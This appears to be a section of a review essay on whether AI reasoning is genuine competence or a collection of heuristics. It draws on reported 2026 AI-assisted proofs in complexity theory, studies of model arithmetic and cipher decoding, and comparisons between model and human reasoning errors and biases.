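Mathematics provides the strongest evidence against a sceptical reading of these errors. In *A beginning for mathematics*, the mathematician Litt (2026) recalls that AI systems couldn't reliably add two numbers three years ago. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December 2026.

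One of the problems that fell in November concerns two functions of a square table of numbers $a_{ij}$, the determinant and the permanent:

$$\det(A) = \sum_{\sigma} (-1)^{\sigma} \prod_{i=1}^{n} a_{i,\sigma(i)}, \qquad \mathrm{perm}(A) = \sum_{\sigma} \prod_{i=1}^{n} a_{i,\sigma(i)}$$

Each sum runs over all the ways $\sigma$ of picking numbers from the table so that exactly one comes from each row and one from each column. For a table with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. With 20 rows, each sum has more than two quintillion terms. The minus signs make a fast method for the determinant possible, and in the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no fast method. His conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science.

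On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains Anthropic's result, which is that any method using only additions and multiplications needs at least about

$$2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

of them for some constant $c > 0$. A polynomial such as $n^k$ equals $2^{k \log n}$, and $(\log n)^{4/3}$ eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of $\log n$, so no polynomial number of operations is enough. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, as Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports, while the best known method takes roughly $2^n$ steps.

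Nobody had solved this problem before, so the models can't have recalled a solution from their training data. Fluent but faulty reasoning can't explain the result either, because Anthropic's proof passed a check by Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Lean gives people a principled reason to trust a formal proof, which Valiant finds missing for a language model's prose.

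The time needed to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices grows roughly as $n^\omega$, and researchers had been trying to find $\omega$ since the late 1960s. Many experts expected it to be 2, and Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had often heard colleagues say so with great confidence. In another result from the same week, OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. A model that simply repeated the most familiar opinion in its field would have favoured 2.

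A checked proof is evidence about the result, but it doesn't show how reliably the model reached it. A system that finds a correct proof in one of every 1,000 attempts has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one in 5,000 attempts ($1 - 0.999^{5000}$), and the checker discards the failures. Checking each step helps even more. If a proof needs 1,000 steps and the model gets each right half the time, its chance of writing the whole proof correctly in one go is $0.5^{1000}$, which is almost zero. If it can check and retry every step, it needs about 2,000 attempts at individual steps on average.

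The proofs are therefore compatible with a model that relies heavily on heuristics to choose its next step, as human mathematicians also do. In some cases, it is also unclear how much of the work the model did. For example, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with internal Claude models. But the proofs do rule out the claim that models can only reproduce solutions they have seen.

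### Whether competence is nothing but heuristics

Some interpretability researchers suspect that heuristics explain models' successes as well as their failures. On this view, a model consists entirely of simple rules learned from data, each layer's rules act on the output of earlier layers, and what looks like reasoning is the combined effect of a great many rules.

The arithmetic and Othello studies give this some support, since partial rules in those models add up to nearly exact results. It would also explain why models often keep working when researchers switch off a component, since other rules can cover the same cases. But simple rules are easier to find than complicated structures, so researchers would tend to report them even if models contained plenty of both.

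Repeated errors across models may be further evidence. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) collects studies in which different models failed in similar ways, including one that found very similar distributions of failures in ten reasoning models. Such similarities would be expected if models trained on similar text learn similar rules. However, the error categories can be very broad. In one of the programming studies, two error types made up 86% of the failures, and one of these, the assertion error, usually means only that the program gave a wrong result.

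The main objection is that the hypothesis, as stated, would fit any computation, because any computation can be broken down into simple functions if there is no limit on how many. A pocket calculator consists of logic gates that each follow a trivial rule, yet nobody would call its addition a heuristic. Supporters reply that they expect a model to be understandable once it is broken down into rules. That is a real prediction, but it doesn't follow from the rules being simple, because a person can understand every gate in a computer without understanding how the computer as a whole works.

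Whether these shortcuts fade is hard to settle from a model's behaviour. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4 decode words in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in online text, so a model that relied on familiar cases should do best there. A model that moved each letter one place at a time should do worse as the number of steps grew. GPT-4's accuracy generally fell with more steps but spiked at 13, and they concluded that it combined memorisation with a noisy form of reasoning. A supporter of the heuristics view can answer that "b becomes a" and "c becomes b" are heuristics too, and that the model can chain only a few of them without error.

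To be refutable, the hypothesis needs a limit on what a rule may do. One reasonable version is that each rule covers a restricted set of inputs and that a model fails where its rules run out. Long addition could test this. The column method needs only 200 cases (ten digits, ten digits, and a carry or no carry), and these cover numbers of any length. If a model gets each column right with probability $q$, independently of the others, it should get an $n$-digit sum right with probability

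$$q^n$$

For $q = 0.9999$, this is 99.8% at 20 digits and 98.0% at 200.

Suppose researchers train a model on sums of up to 20 digits and let it write out its steps but not use a calculator. Suppose they find that its accuracy follows this curve up to 200 digits, for both rare and common numbers, and that altering one internal signal for the carry changes the next digit as predicted in every column. This would be strong evidence against the restricted version, because the model would be applying one procedure far beyond its training cases. A sharp fall in accuracy just above 20 digits would support the restricted version.

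Supporters of the unrestricted claim that everything is heuristics could still call the 200 cases heuristics, although together they make up an algorithm. The claim is therefore little help in judging how far to trust a model. That depends on whether the model's rules, together with any checks, cover the case at hand.

### How far people make the same mistakes

People also use cues that tend to accompany the right answer. For example, the argument "All fish can swim. Salmon can swim. Therefore salmon are fish" sounds fine because the conclusion is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. The flaw is obvious when ducks replace salmon.

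Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, found that models and people both reasoned more accurately when everyday knowledge pointed to the logically correct answer. Models and people were less alike on the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. The larger models did much better than people and showed a different pattern of errors.

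Psychologists measure people's automatic associations with the Implicit Association Test, in which participants sort words or pictures as fast as they can. People are slower when the pairings go against a common stereotype. *When AI Hesitates* (Lai, 2026) describes a version for reasoning models that counts reasoning steps instead of measuring time. The models took more steps on information that defies stereotypes than on information that confirms them, similar to the delay seen in people.

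The cause may still differ. A model may write more because the pairing is rare in its training text, which would resemble the human effect. It may also do so because developers trained it to look out for stereotypes, in which case the extra steps could be part of the correction. Comparing reasoning length with the final answers, and varying how common the pairings are, would help separate these explanations.

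A task's difficulty for people is also a poor guide to whether a model will get it right. Hardly any adult could prove a theorem about the permanent of a matrix, but a child who can spell "strawberry" can count its r's, which models often got wrong until recently.

Human biases are also more stable than those of models, which can change with an update. People still tend to accept arguments because their conclusions are plausible, as psychologists described in the 1980s. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested models from five providers three times over 13 months, asking them to make investment decisions about startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. The successors of retired models had the same bias as their predecessors, but its size and form had changed significantly. Even a model still offered under the same name showed a significantly different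 pattern of bias a year later.
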